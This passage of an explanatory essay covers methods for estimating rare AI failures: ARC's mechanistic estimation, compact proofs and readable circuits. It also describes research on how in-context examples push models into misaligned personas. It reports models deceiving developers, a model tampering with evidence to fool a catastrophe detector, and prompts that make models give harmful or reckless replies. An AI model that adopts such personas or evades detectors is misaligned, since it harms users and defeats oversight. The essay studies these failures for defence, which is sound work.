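ARC then moved to networks simpler than transformers. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each neuron in an MLP computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and, in most of the experiments, outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Wu and colleagues drew the weights at random and didn't train the networks. The task was to estimate a network's average output on normally distributed inputs, given its weights.

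We can calculate a single neuron's average output from its weights and the distribution of its inputs, without running the neuron. Suppose a neuron has two independent, normally distributed inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum is then normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. If the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40.

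Later layers are harder because the values reaching them are no longer normally distributed or independent. To keep track of this, Wu and colleagues use cumulants, a series of statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution, such as lopsidedness. The method, called cumulant propagation, works as follows:

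1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
2. At each layer, use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums.
3. Approximate the rule that replaces negative values with zero by a polynomial, and use it to estimate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and report the mean of the network's output.

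The user chooses the highest order of cumulant to track, $K$. A higher $K$ takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks, where the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ (the number of neurons per layer) grows. Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once need special treatment because they are unusually large. When Wu and colleagues left out this treatment, along with a related correction, the error stopped shrinking with width.

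They proved that for a fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$, while their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Their algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of about $n$ when the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. The proof covers neurons that apply a polynomial to their weighted sum, but the experiments suggest that the result holds more widely.

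At a width of 256, the advantage depended heavily on depth. The best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling when $K$ reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had made little effort to optimise the code.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer of a network with four hidden layers to output whether a value exceeded 3, then estimated how often it did. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. Plain sampling would need about six million runs to be that accurate. The method still beat the alternatives for events nearly 100 times rarer.

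Extreme-value forecasts can also estimate probabilities too low to measure by sampling, but they extrapolate from a model's observed outputs. Wu and colleagues used only the weights and the known input distribution, so theirs are mechanistic estimates of rare events. However, a network with random weights hasn't learned a task, so its rare events aren't task failures.

In May 2026, ARC launched a contest on the platform AIcrowd to improve on the algorithms. ARC acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the algorithms "break down as the depth grows". The contest allowed any method, including sampling, and ranked entries by accuracy and use of computation. The warm-up round used networks with eight layers, and Phase 1 raised this to 32 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026).

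### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that ignores them may give badly wrong estimates. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since training starts from a random network. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be to update the explanation after each step of training so that it always identifies the cumulants that matter.

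Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The small network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the small network stopped being random.

In November 2025, ARC also reported substantial progress on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer and only the last set of weights trained. The explanation of such a network is a collection of numbers describing the function it computes, and ARC thinks an algorithm could learn these numbers during training. ARC had not yet found an efficient way to turn them into an estimate when the hidden layer was large but not enormous.

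ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, shows how hard it is to analyse fully trained networks. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest model that ARC discusses in detail has ten weights and takes a list of two numbers, so it has to pick the smaller one. Its choice depends on whether $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$ is positive, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the two numbers and the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which of six regions of the plane the input falls in. The researchers proved that the model is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, so the model goes wrong only in a sliver beside the line $x_0 = x_1$. The sliver contains about one input in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or one in 13,000,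 which is very close to the measured error rate. Establishing this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so checking every one soon becomes impossible. For a model with 32 weights and an accuracy of 98.5%, the researchers used approximate symmetries to check fewer regions. Their method was roughly as efficient as sampling, and they think they understand the model more or less fully.

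The next model the researchers studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others compute the largest number excluding one of the earlier ones. Using this idea, the researchers built a model by hand that was 99% accurate, though it needed 22 neurons. But they couldn't derive the trained model's 95.3% accuracy from its weights. Most of the remaining neurons had dense connections that were hard to interpret, and the researchers hadn't accounted for the errors in their approximations.

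This is qualitative mechanistic knowledge without a quantitative prediction, in a model with only 432 weights. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough for a mechanistic method to match sampling on this model. Size isn't the main obstacle, since Wu and colleagues beat sampling on random networks with four hidden layers and about 330,000 weights.

ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, the coincidences an explanation depends on and how surprising the model's accuracy remains given the explanation. For example, an explanation that needs a particular weight to be positive adds one bit, because a random weight would be positive half the time. The total should not exceed the bits of optimisation used to select the model. The explanation of the ten-weight model came to about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausible. A complete list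 of a deep network's regions would fail the test, because its total would be far larger than the size of the network itself.

Progress since then has been limited. In June 2026, the ARC researcher who described the mechanistic rule wrote that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". By mid-November, ARC had not announced on its blog a method that could match sampling on trained networks in general.

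### Proofs and readable circuits

A developer might prefer a proof to an estimate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but becomes impractical for longer lists. A proof that uses knowledge of the model's mechanism can be much shorter, because it can cover many inputs at once.

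Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds. Proof length and the tightness of the bound are therefore a useful test of an explanation. The bound is also the kind of claim a safety case needs, since it holds for every input the proof covers.

The main obstacle is the part of the model that an explanation leaves out. Suppose a proof approximates a calculation in 100 places, with an error of up to 0.01 in each. The proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign and add up to 1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total will typically be about 0.1. ARC's methods can use the smaller figure because they presume independence unless there is a reason not to. The resulting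 estimate isn't guaranteed, and it will be wrong if the errors turn out to be correlated.

Leo Gao of OpenAI also wants to understand networks completely, but in a form that people can read. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares this to using a debugger. Printing a few values from a faulty program teaches the programmer a little each time and can mislead, while a debugger lets the programmer see what the program is doing and discover mistaken assumptions. Similarly, when a model's behaviour fits several explanations, a readable circuit could show whether the model is scheming.

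Gao and colleagues trained small language models with most of their weights set to zero, which makes the circuits simpler. To check a circuit, they replace the activity of everything outside it with its average value. If the model can still do the task, the circuit is sufficient. They then do the same to the circuit alone, and conclude that it is necessary if the model fails. These tests give much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a plausible story about what each part does, but they cover only the inputs the researchers try. To predict how often the model will fail on other inputs, they would still have to run the circuit and count the failures, or find a way to calculate the failure rate from the circuit.

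The two programmes would therefore judge the same result differently. For Gao's purposes, knowing what several neurons in the 432-weight model compute is progress, because it would help someone find a fault. ARC considers the explanation incomplete until it leads to a good estimate of the model's accuracy. An unreadable explanation that gave such an estimate would satisfy ARC, but it might be little use to an engineer who wants to know what went wrong.

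Anthropic's interpretability team, like Google DeepMind's, has moved away from seeking complete understanding. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that the team had shifted towards work that is likely to help with safety within about 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, neither of which requires a failure rate derived from the weights.

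### Choosing the inputs and trusting the detector

Even a perfect estimator would only calculate the failure rate for the input distribution $D$ it was given. In ARC's experiments on random networks, $D$ is a simple formula. For a deployed model, $D$ has to describe what users will write, and nobody can work out from the model's weights how often people will, for example, ask for help with homework.

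ARC's researcher accepts that this has to come from data and argues that it is safe to learn it by sampling. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good to its developers, possibly to the point of deceiving them, but nothing has optimised the world's data that way. The argument is reasonable for ordinary users but less convincing for attackers, who choose their prompts to make the model fail.

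It also means that part of the sampling problem remains. If a dangerous kind of prompt is missing from the data, its probability under $D$ depends on the assumptions researchers used to fill the gaps. Suppose they give it a probability of one in a billion, and the true figure is one in a million. If the model always fails on such prompts, the estimated rate of failures from them will be too low by a factor of 1,000, however well the researchers understand the model.

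A developer can partly avoid this by using the estimate to search for failures instead of to predict how often they will occur. $D$ then only has to give some probability to every situation that might arise, and any sign of a catastrophe is a reason to retrain the model. But covering every situation is still difficult. ARC gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when it sees the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Nobody knows the factors, so nobody can write the prompt, yet $D$ has to include it. A failure rate calculated for such a broad distribution also wouldn't be the deployment rate that a safety case needs.

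Errors in the detector $C$ also distort the estimate, because the estimator calculates the probability that $C$ will report a catastrophe. If $C$ misses half of all catastrophes, the estimate will be half the true rate. If $C$ wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, the estimate can't fall below about one in a million, even for a perfectly safe model. Developers who train the model to lower the estimate may also teach it to produce catastrophes that $C$ doesn't recognise, especially if the model is more capable than the detector.

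ARC's proposed solution is mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers would first find an explanation of why $C$ normally reports no catastrophe during training. A second detector, $A$, would flag any output that $C$ accepted for some other reason, such as because the model had tampered with the evidence. Developers would then train the model to keep both $C$ and $A$ at zero. The ARC researcher writes that nobody has stated this idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly on hold while ARC works on explaining why models perform well.

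### Finding an explanation and trusting it

The matching sampling principle is only the claim that a good explanation exists. For practical use, ARC has a second version, in which an algorithm finds the explanation while the network trains, in about the same amount of time. If it takes exactly as long as training, the total compute doubles. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

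Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm that well, no practical analysis of the finished weights would uncover it. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each piece of structure as training adds it. To use this approach, a regulator or outside auditor would need access to the training process or an explanation from the developer, not just the finished weights.

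They would also have to decide whether to trust that explanation. ARC doesn't require it to be readable, and the estimator doesn't have to be able to check it. ARC wants a guarantee that the estimates will be accurate on average over the random choices made in training. That would be a strong result, but hard to confirm for the failures that matter most. A reviewer could compare the estimates for common behaviour with counts, but would have to rely on the theory behind the method for a one-in-a-billion catastrophe, because there would be no count to compare.

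In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, ARC's executive director Paul Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding an explanation of a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network. He puts the second at "less than 50-50", and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

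## What each position asks of research on in-context learning

Suppose a company runs a financial assistant and puts past replies into its prompt as examples of the house style. Some of those replies came from reckless advisers. As the company adds more replies like these, the assistant begins to answer like a reckless adviser, even when customers ask about other topics. The developer can limit the number of examples, monitor the assistant for this change, or retrain the model to resist it.

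People who think qualitative knowledge is enough, people who trust testing, and people who want numbers derived from the mechanism would fund different research on in-context learning. Each should also be able to name a result that would count against their approach. Barez and colleagues mention recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable claims, and behavioural forecasts should be falsifiable too.

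### How a prompt changes a persona

Liu and colleagues followed up on 2025 work by Afonin and colleagues, who showed that narrow harmful examples in a prompt can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions. Telling the model to prioritise the context strengthened the effect. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* connects such effects to a tendency towards self-consistency, in which models act on personas that fit the behaviour already in their context. An assistant's own replies become part of its context, so one reckless answer may make another more likely.

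Harmless examples in a prompt can make a model less aligned, so a filter that removed only harmful examples wouldn't prevent this. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler as questions and answers. After 5 to 10 facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. Kim, Berczi and Ududec repeated the experiment with nine personas and thirteen models, and the chance that a model adopted the persona passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts.

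However, adopting a persona can mean several things. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues found that a model can speak entirely in a persona's voice without changing its behaviour. The company's developer should therefore count how often the model gives reckless advice, not just how often it sounds like a reckless adviser.

### Finding what the examples have changed

Someone who favours qualitative knowledge would ask which internal representation the reckless examples have changed. The search would succeed if researchers could use the same representation to detect the change in new prompts, and if altering that representation also altered the assistant's advice.

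In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a promising candidate in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and to answer the same 240 questions as each one. They averaged the activations over each character's replies, then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary assistant persona. They call the resulting direction the assistant axis. When a model's activations lie far along it, the model is acting much like its usual assistant.

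Lu and colleagues used the axis to track models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with code and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

To test whether this movement matters for safety, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played some role, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The model gave harmful replies more often the further the opening exchange had moved it from the assistant persona, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounted for about 15–27% of the variation in harmful replies. Some of the rest depended on the role, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful replies.

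The axis could help the developer notice that the assistant's persona has changed, but it wouldn't identify the new persona as a reckless adviser. Lu and colleagues changed personas through instructions and conversation rather than lists of examples, so the developer would have to check that examples move the model along the same axis. The check matters because Bigelow and colleagues found that the direction of a steering vector changed abruptly when they computed it from prompts that already contained an example. At equal length, the new vectors also had a weaker effect than the original one.

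Researchers who measure the wrong representation could miss the change altogether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 first-person facts about each of 15 historical personas, and trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones. The facts changed what the model said but had little effect on its internal representation of truth.

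The probe's scores moved further towards "true" for falsehoods the person would have believed than for similar falsehoods the person would have rejected. The gap was 0.88 on the probe's scale, but it was still 0.67 when the facts came from other personas and 0.33 when they were ordinary encyclopedia-style facts, so most of it didn't depend on the particular persona. Fine-tuning on harmful advice changed the representation of truth much more than prompting did. A truth probe might therefore detect a persona that came from training but miss one that came from the prompt.

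Liu and colleagues obtained the kind of result that counts against this approach. In gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they found a direction in the activations that marked prompts inviting the model to continue harmful advice. The direction worked on new prompt templates and carried over from financial advice to extreme sports. It also outperformed all 100 random directions they compared it with.

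Steering along this direction had no clear effect on the model's behaviour. Without steering, 20.3% of replies to the harmful financial prompts were misaligned. Steering against the direction at three increasing strengths gave rates of 12.5%, 12.5% and 18.8%, while random directions gave rates from 6% to 22%. Steering towards the direction should have increased misalignment, but the rate fell to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues could use the direction to detect the dangerous kind of prompt, but not to control the response. They tested only one model and a direction from one layer, so the failure is stronger evidence against that direction than against the whole approach.

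Lu and colleagues had more success in changing behaviour. Their method, activation capping, leaves the model alone unless its activations fall too far from the assistant end of the axis. If $v$ is the axis, $h$ the activation and $\tau$ the lowest position allowed, they replace $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position along the axis. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the limit is 5. An activation at position 7 stays where it is, and one at position 3 moves up to 5.

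In Qwen and Llama, capping led to nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to prompts that assigned a harmful persona, without reducing performance on four tests of ability. These prompts had originally worked 65–89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26–35%. Lu and colleagues chose the limit and the layers by trying various settings and measuring the results.

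### Measuring the curve

A developer who trusts behavioural testing would plot the share of reckless replies against the number of examples in the prompt. Research would then test whether a curve fitted to short prompts predicts the share in longer ones. If it doesn't, that would be a serious failure even if the curve closely fits the measured points, because the developer wants to know about prompts it hasn't tried.

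*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early law for such curves. It treats in-context learning as approximately Bayesian, so each example is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that a reckless adviser wrote the text, and each example is three times as likely to come from a reckless adviser as from a careful one. After $n$ examples the odds are $3^n/999$, so the probability is 42% after six examples and 69% after seven.

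Real models learn less efficiently than this, so the law includes a term for learning efficiency as well as one for the starting odds. Arora and colleagues report that the law accurately predicted the conditions under which examples would bring back behaviour that training had suppressed. It was also as accurate as earlier laws in experiments on GPT-2 models.

Bigelow and colleagues' equation for persona prompts belongs to the same family. It gives the log odds of a matching reply as $a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ for $N$ examples and steering strength $m$, where $b$ is the starting log odds and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how much the examples add.

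Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on steering strengths they had left out of the fit, but they didn't leave out any of the 25 prompt lengths, which ranged from 0 to 128 examples. The test therefore doesn't show that a developer could measure a model with up to 16 examples and predict its behaviour with 128. The developer also couldn't measure a small model and apply the result to a larger one, because Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more.

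Bigelow and colleagues concentrated on predicting the tipping point, where the persona becomes more likely than not. The developer also needs predictions for a lower part of the curve, because it would want to stop long before half of the model's replies were reckless. In an invented case with no steering, where $b = -10$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the tipping point is at 100 examples. The developer can use at most 29 examples to keep the rate of reckless replies below 1%, and at most 9 to keep it below 0.1%.

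Small errors matter more at this end of the curve. If $b$ is really −9, the tipping point falls from 100 examples to 81, but the limit for a rate of 0.1% falls from 9 examples to 4. A method could predict tipping points well and still give the company a limit more than twice the correct one.

Curves for different personas and behaviours can also have quite different shapes. Liu and colleagues varied the number of harmful financial answers or false beliefs in Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt and measured how often the model's coherent replies to other questions were misaligned. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how often Llama identified as the historical person that the facts in its prompt described.

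| Examples or facts in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned replies after financial answers (Liu and colleagues) | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned replies after false beliefs (Liu and colleagues) | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 15.6% |
| Replies that adopt the historical persona (Sturgeon and colleagues) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.2% | 50.4% |

If the reckless financial examples worked like the ones in the first row, a limit of eight examples wouldn't protect the company, because the rate was already at its highest with two. The rate fell in longer prompts, where Gemini refused more often. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for each row, so they couldn't tell whether the rate fell because of the number of examples, the length of the prompt or the particular examples they added.

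The third row is an average over 15 personas, which can mislead because Bigelow and colleagues' equation describes one persona at a time. The model adopted the persona in 10.4% of replies with 6 facts and 25.1% with 10. If the log odds kept growing with the square root of the number of facts, the rate with 32 facts would be about 93%, but the measured rate was 50.4%. The model adopted famous personas 80–100% of the time and obscure ones never, so more facts can't raise the rate much further for the famous ones and may not raise it at all for the obscure ones. This difference between personas may also be why Kim and colleagues' nine took hold so much sooner. The reckless adviser isn't a historical person, famous or obscure, so the developer needs a separate curve for it.

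Curves for ordinary tasks can turn downwards too. In *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from examples that a model had labelled. Performance typically peaked at 500 to 1,000 examples for classification and 100 to 200 for translation. With correct labels it kept improving past those points, so the length of the prompt didn't cause the decline. A developer who had tested only the rising part of the curve would have had no warning of the peak.

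Short tests may also miss a slow change. Lu and colleagues saw little drift in coding conversations, but those conversations lasted at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) examines much longer coding sessions, including one of 1,242 turns. It stops a session at 12 points and asks the model 25 test questions at each. A second model then rates the answers from 0 to 3 on how much they sound like an assistant's. In the long session, the scores were 0.72 points lower on average than after filler text of the same length, so length alone didn't explain the drift.

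Across 23 models, the average gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 points, so we can infer little about one model from another's curve. Replacing earlier parts of the long session with a summary (compaction) didn't close the gap. The company therefore can't assume that shortening a prompt will remove its effect, because the summary may preserve whatever caused the change.

### Deriving the tipping point

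Someone who wants mechanistic magnitudes would try to calculate the curve's slope or tipping point before running the model on any reckless examples. The calculation should be more accurate than a simple guess, such as the average tipping point of other personas. If the guess is just as accurate, or if the calculation works only after someone has adjusted it to fit the model's behaviour, studying the model's internals has added nothing to the forecast.

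In Bigelow and colleagues' theory, $a$ is the squared length of the direction that represents the persona, so researchers should be able to measure it from the activations. In practice, Bigelow and colleagues' steering vectors only approximate that direction, so they fitted $a$ to behaviour like the other constants. To turn the equation into a mechanistic estimate, someone would have to find all four constants in the model's internals.

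Physicists at George Washington University have tried a more direct calculation. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, treat a model's choice between good and bad output as a competition inside an attention head. They run the model on six phrases with the good meaning and average the activations from its second-to-last layer to get a vector $B$. Six phrases with the bad meaning give a vector $D$. Each part of the conversation so far has its own vector $P_i$. They then simplify the whole network to a single attention head and derive the number of good outputs that the model will produce before a bad one:

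$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D)\, e^{P_i \cdot B/T}}{(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\, e^{B \cdot B/T}}$$

Here $T$ is a constant set by the design of the attention heads. The dot products measure how strongly two vectors align. The formula applies when $B \cdot D$ is greater than $B \cdot B$, and the result is rounded up to a whole number. Anything in the prompt that aligns more with $D$ than with $B$ makes the numerator smaller, so the bad output comes sooner. If the numerator is negative, the bad output comes immediately.

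Johnson and Huo illustrate this with $B = (0.8, 0)$, $D = (0.9, 0.5)$ and a conversation with four parts. Two parts have the vector $(0.4, -0.3)$, which favours good output, and two have the vector $(0.2, 0.2)$, which favours bad output. With $T = 1$, each of the favourable parts adds 0.151 to the top of the fraction and each of the unfavourable ones subtracts 0.141. The bottom is 0.152, so

$$n^* = \frac{2 \times 0.151 - 2 \times 0.141}{0.152} \approx 0.14$$

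which rounds up to 1. The model should give one good output and then a bad one. If the unfavourable parts pointed the opposite way, at $(-0.2, -0.2)$, the formula would give four good outputs. A third unfavourable part like the original two would make the first output bad. For the company, this would amount to a limit on the number of reckless examples, calculated without counting any reckless replies.

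Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million weights, using three prompts for each. In 16 of 18 cases, it correctly predicted whether the bad output would come immediately or after a delay. Always predicting an immediate bad output would have been right in 13 cases, only three fewer. The method also makes its prediction after the model has generated one token, so the prediction isn't entirely independent of the output.

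The method has a known weakness with negation. It treated sentences such as "The Earth is not flat" as close to the bad meaning, because their activations resemble those for "flat". This could be a serious problem for persona prompts. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini gave misaligned replies 37.5% of the time when the prompt presented harmful answers as demonstrations, but gave none in 128 replies when the prompt labelled the same answers as negative examples. A useful formula would have to predict this difference.

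Huo and Johnson's follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), extended the theory from one attention head to many layers and tested it on models of up to 12 billion weights. With no constants fitted to behaviour, their rule correctly separated immediate from delayed tipping in 19 of 21 cases. They caution that the two outcomes were unevenly represented and that the cases weren't fully independent. The rule predicts whether tipping will be delayed but not how many examples will cause it, and neither study used instruction-trained assistants of the kind the company would deploy. The two studies come closest so far to deriving a tipping point from internals, but they don't yet give the developer a usable limit.

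Such a calculation may have to include many attention heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how two models with 3 billion weights each use labelled examples in a prompt. The account begins with 95 important attention heads in one model and 94 in the other. A search of the remaining heads found 12 more that mattered in the first model and 17 in the second. Only some of these are induction heads, and the relevant heads differ between models. To predict a rate, researchers would also need to know how strongly these heads act together on a given prompt.

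One way to simplify the problem is to predict what each head does on average. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) does this using statistics about which tokens occur together in a large body of text. The predictions work well for heads with routine jobs, such as attending to repeated tokens. They can't capture the step where a model links two things for the first time within a prompt, because general text statistics contain no information about that link. In-context learning depends on that step, so an average over ordinary text can't replace an analysis of the prompts the company uses. The estimates in ARC's programme also have to be accurate for different contexts.

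### Where the priorities overlap

One experiment could serve all three approaches. Researchers would take an open model susceptible to persona prompts and vary the number of examples from 0 to 128. They would present the same examples both as past replies and as documents, and use safe examples and filler of equal length as controls. At each step they would record the activations and the replies. They would keep several personas and all the longest prompts out of the analysis until the end.

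Researchers looking for a representation could find it using some personas and test it on the others. Those measuring curves could fit them to results from short prompts and predict the results for long ones. Those with a formula based on internals could publish predicted tipping points for the unseen personas before looking at the replies. The controls would help all three groups, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that even irrelevant facts changed their probe's output, and *ContextEcho* needed filler text to separate the effects of a session's content and length.

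The approaches start to conflict when researchers choose a model. Liu and colleagues found the clearest effects in Gemini and Grok, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. They found no consistent effect in the open Qwen and Mistral models they tested, even with 128 examples. Outside researchers can therefore measure curves on the models where the problem is worst, but they have to study internals in models that may behave differently. The developers of Gemini and Grok can do both on their own models.

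Researchers also have to divide their time among the approaches. A behavioural team would want to test many personas, prompt formats and models, because results vary so much between them. A team trying to derive a tipping point would want to study one small model and one simple persona, and might spend a year on them. By then the company may have replaced its model several times. It can measure a new curve for each replacement, but a derivation will save work only if the method carries over to new models. Researchers looking for a representation can start sooner than those attempting a derivation, but they may find a direction like Liu and colleagues', which identifies the prompt but doesn't control the response.

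### Limiting, monitoring or retraining

For discovery, the company should first test behaviour with a wide range of prompts, including questions unrelated to finance. Liu, Berczi and their colleagues found their effects this way, and the method needs no theory of the mechanism. Internal readings are most useful for choosing what to test next. If some customers' conversations move the model far from its usual position on the assistant axis, the developer can read those conversations and test variations of them.

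A monitor is worth using only if it does better than a simpler one. Lu and colleagues found that the text of a user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position on the assistant axis. A classifier that reads only the conversation might therefore provide much of the same warning without access to activations. The company should compare the two on its own prompts, at a false-alarm rate it can tolerate. Harmless role-play would probably set off an alarm based on the axis alone.

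The company's choice of response to an alarm may matter more than the response's precise timing. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports on 1,200 simulated conversations in which models gradually lost a persona they were supposed to keep. The total decline was 13.2 points when the full persona description was repeated on a fixed schedule, and 12.9 when it was repeated only after drift passed a threshold. The decline was 6.9 points when the threshold instead triggered an instruction about the specific behaviour. That instruction slowed the later part of the decline by 87%, compared with 22–38% for the full description and for reminders to reflect. The company would have to check that a similar instruction also works against a persona it doesn't want.

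Before paying for retraining, the developer should know how it changes the curve. Suppose the original model has $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so it tips at 36 examples. One kind of training makes the persona less likely at the start, lowering $b$ to −10. Another halves the influence of each example, lowering $\gamma$ to 0.5. With 8 examples, the first gives reckless replies 0.08% of the time and the second 1%. Both give 12% at 64 examples, but at 200 the first gives 98% and the second 74%. A developer who tested only short prompts would therefore choose the first, which does worse in long ones. Measured curves are enough to avoid this mistake if they cover the lengths the company will use.

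Assurance is harder. Liu and colleagues found that a system message telling Gemini to treat the examples as untrusted evidence eliminated misaligned replies in four tests of 105 replies each, down from 40–56%. That is a large effect for a simple measure. But zero failures in 105 replies is still compatible with a rate of up to 3.5%, and they didn't test attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence. If the company can tolerate one reckless reply in 1,000, it can check the measure with a few thousand realistic conversations for each model and prompt format. If it can tolerate only one in ten million, counting failures is impractical, and nobody can yet derive the rate from the model's internals.

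The company can avoid needing that number by keeping past replies out of the prompt and describing the house style in its own words, though the model could still become reckless for other reasons. If the product depends on past replies as examples, the company can limit how many it includes and monitor the model's new replies, but it would have to accept a failure rate high enough to measure. A mechanistic estimate would be worth the effort for a company that can accept neither option, once the method has predicted tipping points for unseen personas in a model as large as the one the company deploys.
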